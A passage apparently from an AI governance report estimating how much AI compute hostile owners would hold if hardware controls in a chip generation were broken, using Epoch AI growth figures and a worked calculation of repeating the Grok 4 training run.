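A falling share is reassuring if the danger comes from an owner who keeps up with the leading AI developers. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the record for the largest single datacenter doubles every seven months. In September 2024 the record was about 100,000 H100 equivalents. If it keeps doubling at that rate, a cluster of that size freed then would be about one thirty-fifth the size of the record three years later.

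Absolute capacity matters if the danger comes from a task that needs a fixed amount of computing, such as running a stolen model or training one that reaches a known dangerous level. If half of the 15 million H100 equivalents that existed in January 2026 had a broken control, and hostile owners held a tenth of those, they would have 750,000. If 20% were retired each year, they would still have 384,000 after three years. That would be about 0.15% of the world's AI compute if the total grew 2.6-fold each year.

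It would also be plenty to repeat the largest training run of a few years earlier. Epoch AI puts the training of xAI's Grok 4, then the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. At 35% of that speed, the calculation is:

5 × 10^26 ÷ (0.35 × 10^15 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 16.5 million chip-days

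The 384,000 chips would finish the Grok 4 training run in 43 days if their owners could connect them all. After three years of fivefold annual growth, a frontier run would be 125 times larger and would take the same chips almost 15 years. The freed chips would therefore be of little use in a race for the most capable model, but they could still do anything that was possible when they were new. A smuggler with only 10,000 chips would need about four and a half years for the Grok 4 run, so small owners may not have enough computing power even for training at that scale.

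Running a finished model takes far less computing than training it. Epoch AI found that the price of running language models at a fixed level of performance has also fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Part of that fall comes from newer chips and lower profit margins, which don't benefit the owner of old chips. But if better software alone cut the computing needed for the same work to a third each year, a stock of freed chips that lost 20% of its chips annually would still do about 14 times as much of that work after three years.

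The broken generation's share of AI compute also falls only if everyone else keeps buying chips. A treaty that limited the growth of AI compute would remove most of this protection. If the total stayed constant, with new chips only replacing retired ones, the share would be 40% after one year, 32% after two and 26% after three. Such a treaty might rely on controls inside the chips to verify compliance, and a break would then leave its parties with a large stock of unrestrained chips whose share would shrink only slowly.
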